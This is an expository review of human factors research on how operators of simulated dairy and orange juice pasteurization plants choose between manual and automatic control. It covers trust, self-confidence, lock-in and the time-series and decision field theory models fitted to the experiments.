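# How operators choose between manual and automatic control, and how early experience can fix the choice

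## The choice between manual and automatic control

Supervisory control is work in which a person oversees a partly automatic system and decides when to intervene. Pilots supervise autopilots, and process operators supervise the controllers that run pumps and heaters. Many times in a shift, the person in charge must choose whether to do a task by hand or leave it to the machine. Psychologists and engineers have studied that choice since the 1980s, often using a simulated dairy.

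The operator of the dairy watches a screen that shows raw milk flowing from a vat to a heater. A pump sets the rate of flow. The operator can run the pump manually, typing in a rate and changing it after seeing what happens to the milk, or can hand the pump over to an automatic controller. In manual mode, the operator learns how well they run the pump themselves, but almost nothing about how the controller would have handled the same work. In automatic mode, they see the controller's results but get no new evidence about their own skill. The first choice therefore affects what the operator can learn, and someone who starts in the worse mode may never see evidence that the other is better.

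*A Study on Human Trust in Machine under Supervisory Control* (Lee, 2020) quotes Sheridan and Hennessy's 1984 definition of supervising, which covers "initiating, monitoring, and adjusting processes in systems that are otherwise automatically controlled". The dairy operator does all three, and how the plant works matters for interpreting the experiments.

### The simulated plant

Muir and Moray published the best-known milk experiment in 1996, and Lee rebuilt their plant in new software. Raw milk enters a main vat, and a pump sends it to a heater. Milk that leaves the heater between 70 and 85 °C goes to the output vat. Hotter milk has burned and goes to waste, while cooler milk returns to the main vat. The operator tries to pasteurize as much milk as possible while holding the main vat near 500 litres, because the plant crashes if the vat runs dry. In automatic mode, the pump matches its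 rate to the flow of milk into the plant. The heater has no automatic mode, so the operator adjusts the flow and temperature of the steam by hand.

Lee put faults into the pump and its display. The pump delivered the rate the operator requested, 10% more, or a rate that varied randomly around the request. The display was accurate, read 10% too high, or was erratic. Each operator ran nine plants, one for each combination of pump and display behavior, knowing only that equipment problems might make manual or automatic control less effective. Faults of this kind show how trust responds to bad equipment, but they do not cleanly make one mode better than the other.

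*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) describes an experiment that impaired manual and automatic control one at a time. It used Pasteurizer II, a simulation of an orange juice plant. The three control points are the pump for incoming juice, the steam pump and the heater. The goal is to produce as much juice as possible without burning it or having to recycle it. Each trial lasted four minutes and began in automatic mode, and the operator could disengage the automation at any time.

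Twenty-four people ran 38 trials each over three days. The first day was training, without faults. The second and third days each began with six fault-free trials, followed by ten in which a fault affected either automatic or manual control and grew from trial to trial. Half the operators had the automatic faults first, and the other half had the manual faults first. The experimenters knew when each mode was faulty, so they could see whether operators switched away from it.

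Because each trial started in automatic, every operator saw the controller at work at least briefly in every trial, but saw their own manual performance only if they disengaged it. Gao and Lee therefore treat automatic performance in this plant as always visible and manual performance as hidden until the operator tries it. The reverse would be true of a plant that started each trial in manual.

### Trust, self-confidence and reliance

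Researchers have used the word "trust" inconsistently, to mean an expectation, a willingness to take a risk, or the act of depending on someone. In *Trust in automation* (2004), Lee and See define it as the operator's attitude that the automation will help achieve the goal when the outcome is uncertain and the operator stands to lose by a failure. Self-confidence is the corresponding attitude towards one's own ability to do the task manually. It can change from moment to moment, and Gao and Lee distinguish it from self-efficacy, which they regard as a lasting personality trait.

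Reliance, by contrast, is the behaviour of using the automation. Researchers often measure it as the share of time the operator has the automation engaged. An operator who leaves the pump on automatic for three minutes of a four-minute trial has a reliance of 75%, whatever they think of the controller.

Calibration is how closely an operator's trust matches what the automation can do. An operator can trust a poor controller too much or a good one too little. The corresponding failures of behaviour are misuse and disuse. In 1997, Parasuraman and Riley defined misuse as overreliance on automation and disuse as its neglect or underutilization.

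Lee and See illustrate misuse with the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Their example of disuse is paper mills where operators rejected automatic controllers, which undermined the controllers' potential benefit. Leaving a good controller off is not disuse, however, if setting it up takes more effort than it saves. An operator can sensibly work by hand in that case, even while trusting the controller completely.

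### From belief to behaviour

That last case shows why Lee and See distinguish attitude from behaviour. They use a framework from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs give rise to attitudes, attitudes to intentions, and intentions to behaviour. The dairy operator, for example, watches the controller hold the vat level steady and comes to believe it is capable of doing so. This belief contributes to trust, an attitude that is partly emotional. Trust helps form an intention to leave the pump on automatic next time, and the intention becomes reliance when the operator engages the controller.

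Gao and Lee measure the intention as a preference, calculated as trust minus self-confidence. A positive value favours automatic control and a negative value favours manual control. An operator with modest trust in the controller may still prefer it if they have even less confidence in their own ability to control the pump. An operator with high trust but even higher self-confidence will prefer manual control.

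Lee and See list workload, perceived risk and the effort of engaging the automation, alongside self-confidence, as factors that shape the operator's intention. They also include curiosity, because people sometimes accept worse performance for a while to learn how a system behaves. Once the operator has decided, lack of time or a mistake in configuring the automation can still prevent them from acting on the decision. An operator with milk about to burn may trust the controller and intend to use it, but run out of time to switch it on.

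Social circumstances also affect the choice. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) mentions an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. The managers' presence probably didn't change how much the operators trusted the equipment. Bainbridge connects the story with the value people put on their own skill and with the misery of a job that is boring but carries responsibility.

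People who trust automation more do not necessarily use it more. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed published correlations between trust and reliance across people and found that the average was quite low. This leaves open whether a change in one person's trust changes how much that person uses the automation, which matters more to anyone following an operator over time.

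*The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a similar result from 17 Army aviators who performed four simulated flight tasks at once, each with automation available. Using the automation 10% more was associated with about one extra point of task score. Yet neither the aviators' general propensity to trust technology nor their trust in this particular system predicted how much they used it. Their use depended on the kind of task, and they were more inclined to hand over tracking and resource management. They were also more likely to follow a prompt to engage the automation when their workload was high.

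With only seventeen participants, the study could not rule out a modest effect of trust. Its questionnaires also covered trust and workload but not the aviators' confidence in flying the tasks themselves, which is the other factor in their preference. *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) found that the difference between trust and self-confidence was associated with use of the automation. A trust score alone is therefore a poor predictor of whether an operator will use automation, and it is equally hard to judge an operator's opinion of automatic mode from the hours spent in it.

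### Inertia and lock-in

Operators' trust declines gradually after a fault and recovers gradually after the repair. Trust and reliance have inertia, meaning that their present levels depend partly on their recent ones and so lag behind events. In the version of their model that they fit to the orange juice data, Gao and Lee give equal weight to the previous level of trust and the latest belief about the controller.

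Suppose, with invented figures, that a fault has lowered an operator's trust in the controller to 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The controller is then repaired and runs perfectly while the operator watches, so the operator's belief in it goes straight to 1. Leaving out random variation, trust rises to 0.6 at the next step, then to 0.8, then to 0.9. Trust lags behind belief, but it will catch up if the operator watches a little longer.

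Now suppose that the operator switched to manual during the fault and cannot see the controller after its repair. Their belief about it stays at 0.2. Each step averages the old trust of 0.2 with this belief, so trust stays at 0.2 too. If the controller is the better option, this is lock-in, where the operator stays in the worse mode because, while using it, they get no evidence that the other is better.

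Inertia passes if the evidence keeps coming, but lock-in can persist because the operator's own choice has cut the evidence off. Waiting does not by itself end lock-in, though something else might, such as a colleague's report or the operator's curiosity.

On the first trial after a repair, an operator who is still catching up and one who has stopped learning may both be in manual, with the same low trust. Even a long stay in manual does not show that an operator has stopped learning. In Gao and Lee's model, the switching threshold is how far preference must move past zero before the operator changes mode. When they set it very high in simulation, the first decision became permanent. Such a threshold could keep an operator in one mode even when both are fully observable, so more evidence of the same sort would not help.

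Some operators stay with one mode, and this can be the right choice. Lee's milk experiment produced usable data from nine operators. During the experimental runs, three of them controlled the pump only by hand and three used only the automatic mode. Because these six were evenly divided between the modes, a general liking for machines or a general suspicion of them cannot explain why they never switched. None of the six was necessarily using the worse mode, since they had all practised both in training and may have known which suited them.

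Operators can become locked in to either manual or automatic control. They can see how well an automatic pump controller works only while it is controlling the pump, so an operator who stays in manual never finds out. An operator who never turns the automation off has just as little chance to discover that they could do better by hand. This second kind of lock-in was more likely in the orange juice plant, which started under automatic control.

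Long use of automatic control can also weaken an operator's manual skill because, as Bainbridge observes, physical skills deteriorate without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to adjust and when. A formerly experienced operator who has spent a long time monitoring may take over and make the process oscillate around its target. Such an operator might have done better in manual at the start, but would now do worse. Staying in automatic has made an initially wrong choice right, and a trial of manual control at this point would only confirm it. The controller does not deteriorate from disuse in this way, although poor maintenance can degrade it.

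### Systems with more than two modes

The discussion so far treats the choice as two-way, which fits the orange juice plant, where operators mostly spent an entire trial in one mode or the other. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often more graded than their account of engaging and disengaging suggests, and Gao and Lee say that many systems do not fit the labels "automatic" and "manual". Even the milk plant is a mixture, since an operator with the pump on automatic still controls the steam by hand.

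Real plants also switch between the modes over time. Bainbridge describes process plants in which normal running and shut-down may be automatic while start-up and abnormal conditions are manual. An operator might have years of evidence about how the controller handles normal running but none about how it would handle a start-up. Automation can also take over different parts of a task. It may gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry it out, and a person may accept its readings but refuse to let it act.

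A single figure for reliance can be misleading. An operator who spends half the time in automatic may be switching back and forth on one pump, which gives them evidence about both modes, or always automating one pump and never another, which gives them no evidence about the alternative for either pump. Trust can also be specific to one controller. Lee and See report that a fault in one controller did not lower operators' trust in similar controllers that worked independently of it. It therefore makes sense to measure reliance separately for each function and set of conditions. When a function has several modes that can't be used at the same time, and operators can learn how good a mode is only by using it, they have to judge every mode except the current one from memory or hearsay.

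## Measuring what drives an operator's choice

Anyone who wants to know why an operator switches between manual and automatic control needs four records: how far the operator trusts the controller, how confident they are of doing its work by hand, how much of the time they have it engaged, and which faults the equipment had. John Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, collected such records in four experiments with a simulated pasteurization plant. Lee, who later wrote the review with See and the model with Gao, published the main results with Neville Moray in two papers. The 1992 paper deals with how trust changes, and the 1994 paper with how trust and self-confidence together lead to use. (Jieun Lee, who rebuilt Muir and Moray's milk plant in 2020, is a different researcher.)

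### What to record

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) reports that Lee and Moray's operators ran two pumps and a heater, and could set each to automatic or manual. They could trust one controller while rejecting another, so questions about trust should name the controller. Operators asked about "the system" may average their trust across controllers that they see very differently. Lee and See report that trust was also independent of self-confidence in the 1994 study, so a rating of one cannot replace a rating of the other.

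The wording of the question matters too. Lee and Moray had operators rate their trust in what the automation achieves, how it works, and what its designers meant it for. Changes in the plant's performance showed up mostly in the first rating, while the presence or absence of a fault had most effect on the second. A researcher who asks only whether the controller gets good results may not find out that an operator has noticed it behaving oddly.

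Operators need to rate their self-confidence as often as their trust, because it also changes. In the orange juice experiment, Gao and Lee averaged the ratings of six operators who met the manual faults first and heard sounds linked to the state of the plant. Their self-confidence dropped slightly during the manual faults and recovered slightly afterwards. It rose much more when they took manual control during the automatic faults. A single rating at the start of the day would have missed that rise, which was part of the reason for staying in manual.

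Use is simple to record as the share of each trial spent in automatic, but faults are harder to record. Lee and Moray's faults made the equipment deliver something other than what the operator had asked for. Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2\*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, give the average errors as 15, 20, 30 and 35%, with random variation around them, which Lee and Moray coded as 1, 2, 3 and 4. The steps between these codes are uneven, since the error grows by five percentage points from 1 to 2 and by ten from 2 to 3. When Raeth and Reising needed a code for larger faults in a cockpit, they used 5 for total failure, while Lee thought 5 would more likely represent an error of 45%. Recording the raw percentages in the fault log avoids the problem.

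An operator's trust depends on the kind of fault as well as its size. Muir and Moray found in 1996 that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance, so production figures alone can't explain every drop in trust. Lee and See, citing Muir and Moray among others, report that a small fault with unpredictable results damaged trust more than a large constant one. An operator can compensate for a pump that always delivers 10% too much, but can't do so if the error varies unpredictably.

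### How trust falls and recovers

Lee and Moray analysed their ratings as a time series, meaning that they treated each operator's trials as a sequence in which one value can depend on those before it. Raeth and Reising reproduce the 1992 equation, which comes to this when multiplied out:

trust(t) = 0.570 × trust(t−1) − 0.740 × fault(t) + 0.296 × fault(t−1) + 0.062 × performance(t) − 0.013 × performance(t−1)

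Here t is the current trial and t−1 is the previous one, six minutes apart. Trust ranges from 1 to 10. Fault is a code from 1 to 4, or 0 if there is no fault, and performance is a percentage of the best the plant could do.

The first term represents the inertia of trust, carrying over 57% of its level from the last trial. The second subtracts the immediate damage from a fault, about three-quarters of a point for each step in the fault code. The third adds back some trust if the previous trial had a fault, because the previous trust rating already includes that damage and carrying over 57% of it would overstate how long it lasts. With this correction, 17% of the initial drop remains one trial later. A loss of performance affects trust for longer, with 36% of its initial effect remaining after one trial.

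The same equation shows how a transient fault differs from a lasting one. The table gives the change in trust for a fault of code 3, in points on the ten-point scale. These values were calculated from the coefficients, assuming that performance stays level.

| Trial | Fault in the first trial only | Fault in every trial |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.2 | −2.2 |
| 2 | −0.4 | −2.6 |
| 3 | −0.2 | −2.8 |
| 4 | −0.1 | −2.9 |

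Most of the fall in trust comes immediately, whether or not the fault persists. Trust then rises again if the fault has gone, or keeps falling towards a loss of 3.1 points if it hasn't. Researchers could not distinguish the two cases from a rating taken after the first trial, so a study needs several trials after a fault starts and several more after the repair.

According to Lee and See, real operators' trust declined during lasting faults only until they understood the fault and learned to accommodate it. The right-hand column leaves this out. The equation can represent it only through performance. If an operator works around the fault and regains 20 percentage points of performance, trust eventually rises by about 2.3 points with the fault still present. The equation can't represent understanding that reassures an operator without improving output.

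A second difficulty is that the equation is linear, so it predicts that trust rises after a repair exactly as fast as it fell and returns to its old level. Lee and See, and also Gao and Lee, report that the trust of Lee and Moray's operators did not fully recover when the pump's reliability improved. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* lists among the field's main findings that failures change trust much more than successes do. An analyst with enough data should therefore estimate separate coefficients for the onset of a fault and for its repair. However, recovery may be incomplete only because an operator who has switched to manual has not seen the repaired pump at work.

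The equation goes back only one trial because Lee and Moray found that adding earlier trials did not improve the fit. Moray concluded that people in this situation look no further than "one back". Older events still count indirectly, because trust on the previous trial itself depended on the trial before it, but their weight shrinks with each step back.

The coefficients also apply only to six-minute steps. Because 57% of any remaining loss of trust carries over to the next step, the loss halves in about seven and a half minutes. Raeth and Reising used the same coefficients in a simulated air mission with twelve-second steps, which would shorten the halving time to about fifteen seconds. They acknowledged that the original interval would have given more accurate results. Anyone using the equation with a different time step should fit the coefficients again.

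### From trust to use

Trust alone could not account for what the operators did, and in the second of the four experiments Lee brought in self-confidence. The resulting equation, published in 1994, has this form in Raeth and Reising's account:

use(t) = φ × use(t−1) + A₁ × (trust(t) − self-confidence(t)) + A₂ × bias + A₃ × noise(t)

Use is the percentage of the work that the operator gives to the automation. The weight φ measures the inertia of use, or how strongly present use depends on past use. A₁ measures how strongly the operator acts on their preference. Bias is the operator's general acceptance of automation, whatever they think of this controller, and noise stands for unknown events.

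John Lee reports that the model explained between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in how much operators used the controllers. In the third experiment, it also described use under different fault conditions, which matters because an equation can fit one set of faults by luck. The same experiment showed that the biases estimated from each operator's behaviour corresponded to that operator's general attitudes towards automation. This suggests that the bias term represents more than whatever the other terms failed to explain.

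The percentages are high, but they do not show how much trust and self-confidence contribute to the predictions. Suppose an operator runs the first ten of 20 trials in manual and the rest in automatic. Someone who knew nothing about the operator's attitudes could predict the same mode as last time and be right on 18 of the 19 trials that have a predecessor. The only miss would be the switch, which is the one event worth explaining. The 1994 equation includes last time's use and a bias for each operator, so part of its success must come from operators staying in the same mode and from stable differences between them. A researcher applying it to new data should first fit it without the preference term, then add the term and see how much the predictions improve, especially on trials where the operator changes mode.

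The timing of the ratings can also mislead. The equation relates use in a trial to preference in the same trial. If operators give their ratings after the trial, they may trust the controller more because they have just spent six minutes watching it work. Ratings from the end of the previous trial are a fairer test of whether attitude leads to use.

Subtracting one rating from the other also assumes that a point of trust matters as much as a point of self-confidence, and Raeth and Reising suggest giving each its own weight. The subtraction gives the same preference for an operator with trust of 9 and self-confidence of 7 as for one with 4 and 2, but the second is in a much worse position. Lee and See describe drivers whose low trust in automated hazard signs and low self-confidence together increased their workload. It is safer to record both ratings and check that the subtraction loses no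 information.

Raeth and Reising themselves chose the weights for their simulated pilots. The pilot meant to represent an experienced operator had a weight of 0.80 on preference and 0.10 on bias, while the inexperienced pilot had 0.33 and 0.57. Both had a weight of 0.10 on previous use and a neutral bias of 50%. Suppose each has been giving 60% of the work to the automation, and trust then falls 20 points below self-confidence on a percentage scale. The inexperienced pilot's use of the automation drops to 28%, and the experienced pilot's drops to an impossible minus 5%.

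### All manual or all automatic

A straight-line equation can produce impossible values because it adds the same amount of use for every extra point of preference. Actual operators responded differently. As Gao and Lee explain, earlier studies had found that an S-shaped curve, the logit function, described the relation between preference and use better than a straight line. Their own simulated operators followed such a curve closely:

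percentage using automatic = 100 / (1 + e^(−s × (x − b)))

In this formula, x is preference, s sets how steep the curve is, and b is the preference at which half the operators use the automation. For the simulated operators, s was 5.13 and b was −0.09. At a preference of zero, the formula gives 61% in automatic, so the operators lean slightly towards the automation even when trust and self-confidence are equal. At +0.3 it gives 88%, and at −0.3 it gives 25%. The curve flattens further out. Going from +0.5 to +0.6 adds less than two percentage points, while the same step near the middle adds almost thirteen.

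So a small loss of trust strongly affects the choice of an operator who is nearly undecided but has almost no effect on one with a strong preference. This is one reason trust ratings can change without any visible change in behaviour. If the operators in a study all strongly prefer one mode, the correlation between trust and use will be close to zero, but this does not show that trust plays no part.

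The orange juice operators mostly kept to one mode for a whole trial, so a figure of 61% on the curve means roughly that 61 operators in 100 choose automatic, not that a typical operator spends 61% of a trial in it. Researchers should plot the individual trials before averaging them. If the trials cluster near 0% and 100% of the time in automatic, researchers should model the chance of choosing automatic instead of the share of time spent in it.

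Several things push operators towards using only manual or only automatic control. A controller is either engaged or not, so even an operator who mildly prefers it must engage it fully. Preference also changes slowly and may not reverse within a four-minute trial. In Gao and Lee's model, the switching threshold keeps operators from changing mode at every small fluctuation in preference. When they set the threshold to zero, the simulated operators switched back and forth during each trial, which the real operators had not done. Lee and See add that feedback can lead two operators with almost the same initial trust to opposite choices. One engages the automation, sees it work and may come to trust it more, while the other starts with slightly less trust, uses manual control and so doesn't see the automation work.

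### The rule in other tasks

Muir and Moray's two experiments support the rule that operators use the automation they trust. Trust and use had a high positive correlation, and operators rejected automation they distrusted in favor of manual control. Distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to an independent component or to other systems. This agrees with Lee and Moray's finding that trust is specific to a particular controller. It also suggests that distrust spreads within a component but not beyond it, so separate trust ratings for two functions of one pump would probably move together.

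The later replication tests a different part of Muir and Moray's work, their account of what trust consists of. In the original, faith mattered most at first, followed by dependability and then predictability. Jieun Lee repeated the procedure with 12 male students, and later with engineering students. Dependability was generally the best predictor of overall trust throughout. *Revisiting human-machine trust* (Lee, Yamani and colleagues, 2021), the published replication, also reports that faith was not the best predictor. Researchers therefore can't assume a fixed order of stages when deciding which questions to ask early on.

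Jieun Lee also found that faults had relatively small effects on trust in the process control tasks, and that trust recovered once the machine ran without errors. The small effects are hard to reconcile with Muir and Moray's finding that any sign of incompetence reduced trust significantly. A moderate effect can go undetected with only twelve people, so the first replication weakens confidence in the size of the original result more than in its direction.

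De Vries, Midden and Bouwhuis also found a correlation between trust and use in a 2003 study of route planning, a different task from running the pasteurizer. Another driving study, described by Lee and See, comes closer to testing the role of self-confidence. When a navigation aid made errors, drivers in a familiar city lost more trust in it and relied on it less than drivers in an unfamiliar city. The drivers who knew the city were more confident of finding their own way, so they had more reason to stop using the aid after the same errors.

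The rule also holds, more weakly, for human partners. *The dynamics of trust* (Lewandowsky, Mundy and Tan, 2000) compared operators who could hand a pump to an automatic controller with operators who thought they were handing it to another person. The same controller ran the pump in both cases. Trust and delegation were correlated for both groups, but less strongly when operators believed the partner was human. Their decision then also depended on how trustworthy they thought they seemed to others, which did not affect delegation to the machine.

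Patton tested the rule more strictly by varying the difficulty of the task in three experiments on automation that people switch on for themselves. In the first, participants managed a warehouse while doing a second task. They used the automation more when their trust was higher and their self-confidence lower. Making the work harder did not change how much they used it, but it did not change their self-confidence either. The result therefore does not rule out that difficulty affects the choice by making people doubt themselves.

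In the second experiment, participants looked for hostile ships at four levels of difficulty. This time, use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest levels. Preference was again related to use, but Patton asked about trust and self-confidence only at the end, so the ratings could not show whether preference had changed with difficulty. In the third experiment, participants did the same task and reported how hard it felt. Both perceived workload and changes in the difference between trust and self-confidence influenced use. Preference predicted use in all three experiments, but a study that leaves out perceived workload will miss part of why people switch the automation on.

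### Where ratings fail to predict behaviour

Trust ratings most clearly failed to predict use of automation in Ranes and colleagues' study of 17 Army aviators. Each aviator flew four trials of about five minutes, two with automation set to 70% reliability and two with it set to 90%. They filled in a questionnaire about their general trust in technology before the trials, and one about their trust in this automation after each trial.

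In the two questionnaires, aviators who trusted technology in general gave the automation higher ratings. Neither score predicted whether they switched it on unprompted or followed a prompt to do so, and the reliability setting had no detectable effect on use. Use differed greatly between tasks. Out of 68 trials for each task, the aviators switched the automation on unprompted in 59 for resource management and 51 for tracking, but in only 25 for communications and 24 for system monitoring. Their average workload rating was 20.8 where they followed prompts and 15.9 where they did not.

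These results are evidence against using a trust questionnaire instead of observing behaviour. They are weaker evidence against the 1994 equation, which needs self-confidence ratings that this study lacked. The aviators also gave only one trust score per trial for automation that covered four tasks. If an aviator trusted it with tracking but not with communications, a single score could not show which task they would hand over. The experimenters created the two levels of reliability by adjusting how quickly and how closely the automation responded. Someone busy with four tasks may not notice such a difference in five minutes, which could explain why reliability had no apparent effect.

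Ratings also mislead when people use the scale differently, since one operator's 7 may express the same attitude as another's 5. Comparing operators mixes these habits with real differences in trust, which may partly explain why Patton and Wickens found such a low average correlation across people. Subtracting each operator's average from their ratings removes the habit and leaves the changes, which the time-series equations are meant to explain. It also removes everything stable about the operator, so someone whose ratings and mode never change contributes nothing to the analysis. That person's data cannot separate a steady preference from a general bias, however many trials there are.

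People who know about a fault can also keep using automation they don't trust. Lee and See cite work by Victor Riley in which people went on relying on faulty automation when they knew about the fault in advance, presumably because they knew what to expect from it. A low rating from such a person may describe the controller accurately but still be a poor predictor of whether they will switch it off.

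One way to check a rating is to record how often the operator looks at the automation. Muir and Moray found that operators monitored automation less the more they trusted it, and in John Lee's fourth experiment operators likewise monitored untrusted controllers more often. Monitoring could also help explain why using the automation improved the aviators' scores but did not lower their workload ratings. Ranes and colleagues suggest that the aviators kept watching the automation even when it was performing reliably. If so, the time they spent in automatic would make them look more trusting than they were.

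## Predicting a sequence of choices with a model

The equations that Lee and Moray fitted have no term for whether the operator could see the controller at work, so they can't represent lock-in. Gao and Lee's model, extended decision field theory, tracks what each choice lets the operator see. It builds on an older theory of how people make a single decision.

### A theory of one decision

*Decision Field Theory* (Busemeyer and Townsend, 1993) treats a decision as a process that takes time. As a person deliberates, their attention shifts between possible outcomes, which changes how good each option looks. These momentary comparisons add up to a preference, and the person acts once it is strong enough.

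Gao and Lee illustrate the idea with an operator who has two possible faults in mind, one in the automation and one that would spoil manual control. Automatic control loses 500 points if the automation is faulty and gains 500 if the other fault occurs. Manual control gains 200 in the first case and loses 200 in the second. Suppose the operator is giving 40% of their attention to the automation fault and 60% to the manual one. Automatic control then seems worth 0.4 × (−500) + 0.6 × 500 = 100 points, and manual control −40. The difference of 140 adds to the preference for automatic. If attention swings the other way a moment later, the difference is −140. The update at each moment n is:

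preference(n) = (1 − s) × preference(n−1) + d + noise(n)

Here d is the average difference between the options, the noise comes from wandering attention, and s is the share of the old preference that fades at each step.

A higher threshold for acting makes choices more accurate but slower. In an example calculated in *Survey of decision field theory* (Busemeyer and Diederich, 2002), raising the threshold from 1 to 2.5 increased the chance of choosing the better of two options from 58% to 69%, but the decision took six times as long.

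Gao and Lee made two changes to the original equation, in which a constant difference d between the modes pushes preference towards d/s. With s at 0.5, for example, an advantage of 0.2 eventually produces a preference of 0.4. One change was to multiply d by s, which makes preference settle at d itself. An operator with enough time and information then ends up with a preference equal to the real difference between the modes.

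The other change matters more for supervisory control. Decision field theory models a single decision, but an operator chooses repeatedly, and each choice of mode affects what they know when they make the next. Gao and Lee linked these decisions by adding beliefs about each mode, which the operator updates from experience.

### The equations

Each mode has a capability, a number for how well it does the job at that moment. The operator has a belief about each capability. While they can see how a mode performs, their belief moves towards the truth:

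belief(n) = belief(n−1) + (capability(n−1) − belief(n−1)) / b₁

While they can't see it, their belief moves back towards where it began:

belief(n) = belief(n−1) + (initial belief − belief(n−1)) / b₀

Trust then follows the belief about the automation, and self-confidence follows the belief about manual control:

trust(n) = (1 − s) × trust(n−1) + s × belief in automation(n) + noise(n)

self-confidence(n) = (1 − s) × self-confidence(n−1) + s × belief in manual control(n) + noise(n)

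preference(n) = trust(n) − self-confidence(n)

The two noise terms are separate, each with variance σ². An operator in manual switches to automatic when preference rises above the threshold θ, and one in automatic switches to manual when it falls below −θ. Between those limits, the operator keeps the current mode. Two operators with the same preference can therefore be in different modes if one's preference entered this range from above and the other's from below.

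| Parameter | What it controls | Setting for the orange juice data |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | How slowly belief follows a capability the operator can see (1 means at once) | 2 or 10, depending on the display |
| b₀ | How slowly belief about an unseen mode returns to its initial value (1 means at once) | A medium value, such as 50 |
| s | Weight of the latest belief in trust and self-confidence (1 means no inertia) | 0.5 |
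| σ² | Variance of the noise in trust and in self-confidence | Printed as 0.1 or 0.2, depending on the display |
| θ | Switching threshold | 0.27 |
| z | Initial preference | 0.3, in favour of automatic |

The choice of belief equation depends on the equipment. Gao and Lee call automation mode-dependent if the operator can judge it only while using it, as with the automatic sorter on a photocopier. Radar is mode-independent because an air traffic controller can watch how well it works even while ignoring its information. Manual control can also be either kind.

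Under the equation for the unseen mode, an operator's belief about a controller returns to their first impression while they aren't using it. Suppose an operator first thinks well of a controller, sees it fail and switches to manual. With b₀ at 50, half of the damage to their belief disappears in about 34 steps, although they have seen nothing new. They may then go back to the controller because the bad experience has faded. If their first impression was poor, their belief returns to that poor impression instead. Only a very large b₀ keeps the belief where the fault left it. In the model, first impressions therefore have a lasting influence that later experience can't remove. Whether real operators forget in this way is an open question.

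### Two operators with the same controller

An example with invented figures shows how the parts of the model work together. Automatic control has a capability of 0.8 and manual control 0.6, so automatic is better. Both operators judge their manual skill correctly, at 0.6. The threshold is 0.15, b₁ is 2, s is 0.5, and there is no noise. Trust starts equal to belief, and each operator starts in the mode they prefer.

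The first operator's trust in the automation starts at 0.7. Their preference is +0.1, so they start in automatic, where they can see the controller. Their trust rises towards 0.8, reaching 0.725 after one step and 0.75 after two, so they never have a reason to switch to manual.

The second operator rates the automation 0.5, which gives a preference of −0.1, and starts in manual. If the automation is mode-dependent, their belief and trust stay at 0.5, their preference stays at −0.1, and they never switch. The value of b₀ makes no difference, because the belief never moves from its initial value.

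If the same operator can always see how the controller would perform, their preference changes as follows.

| Step | Belief in automation | Trust | Preference | Mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | −0.100 | Manual |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.575 | −0.025 | Manual |
| 2 | 0.725 | 0.650 | 0.050 | Manual |
| 3 | 0.763 | 0.706 | 0.106 | Manual |
| 4 | 0.781 | 0.744 | 0.144 | Manual |
| 5 | 0.791 | 0.767 | 0.167 | Automatic |

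By step 1 this operator already believes that the automation is better than they are, but they don't switch until step 5, because trust lags behind belief and preference must then exceed the threshold. The switch would come at step 3 with no inertia in trust (s = 1), and at step 2 with inertia but no threshold. A less informative display (b₁ = 10) would delay the switch much more, to step 19.

A threshold of 0.2 or more would keep this operator in manual control permanently, even with the controller in full view, because the true advantage of automatic control is only 0.2 and the operator's preference for it can't rise above that.

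### What chance does to a settled choice

The noise in the model represents everything besides perceived capability that affects trust and self-confidence from moment to moment. Without noise, the second operator's preference stays at −0.1 in the mode-dependent case. If trust and self-confidence each have noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, preference varies around −0.1 with a standard deviation of about 0.16. The equations imply that it will rise above 0.15 roughly once in 20 steps, and the operator will then try automatic control.

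That trial gives them the evidence they lacked. Their belief rises from 0.5 to 0.65 after one step in automatic and to 0.76 after three. Once trust has caught up, preference fluctuates around +0.2 and falls below −0.15, the point at which the operator returns to manual, only about once in 70 steps. Operators therefore leave the worse mode by chance more often than they leave the better one.

The wrong choice lasts much longer when the noise is smaller. Halving the noise's standard deviation to 0.05 raises the average wait from about 20 steps to about 1,000. With noise, lock-in in this model eventually ends, but it can be brief or last longer than a working life, depending on how large the ordinary fluctuations in preference are compared with the distance to the threshold.

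### The fit to the orange juice experiment

Gao and Lee validated the model on data from a 2002 thesis by K. A. See, Lee's co-author on the review of trust. The data came from the 24 operators who ran the simulated juice plant in four-minute trials. See studied whether sound could help people supervise the process. Half the operators heard a continuous sound that changed with the state of the plant, and the other half heard noise unrelated to it. Operators who heard the informative sound had better calibrated trust, and when the automation became faulty, they adjusted their trust in it and their use of it sooner.

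In the model, the informative sound corresponds to a b₁ of 2, so the operator's belief moves halfway to the truth at each step. The uninformative noise corresponds to a b₁ of 10 and a larger random variation. Gao and Lee chose these values partly because they fitted the data. The model therefore describes the effect of the sound but did not predict it, and a designer couldn't have used it to forecast how much a new display would help.

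The researchers simulated 100 operators over 28 trials and compared the results with the percentage of real operators who spent a given share of a trial in automatic control.

| Display | Faults that came first | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Automatic | 74% |
| Sound | Automatic | 77% |
| Noise | Manual | 77% |
| Sound | Manual | 79% |

Each of the four conditions had only six operators, so one person's choices make up a sixth of the data in a row of this table. A single person could also affect the results for self-confidence. For the operators who heard noise and had the manual faults first, the model's self-confidence correlated with the reported ratings at only 0.47, and Gao and Lee trace much of the discrepancy to one operator whose self-confidence collapsed when the fault began. The other correlations ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for trust and from 0.82 to 0.86 for self-confidence.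 These are encouraging because the parameter search aimed to match use of the automation rather than the ratings.

However, Gao and Lee tuned the model on the same trials they used to judge it. A forecast would have to use settings from one group of operators to predict the results of another. Gao and Lee acknowledge that a good fit is not enough and call for data from other tasks.

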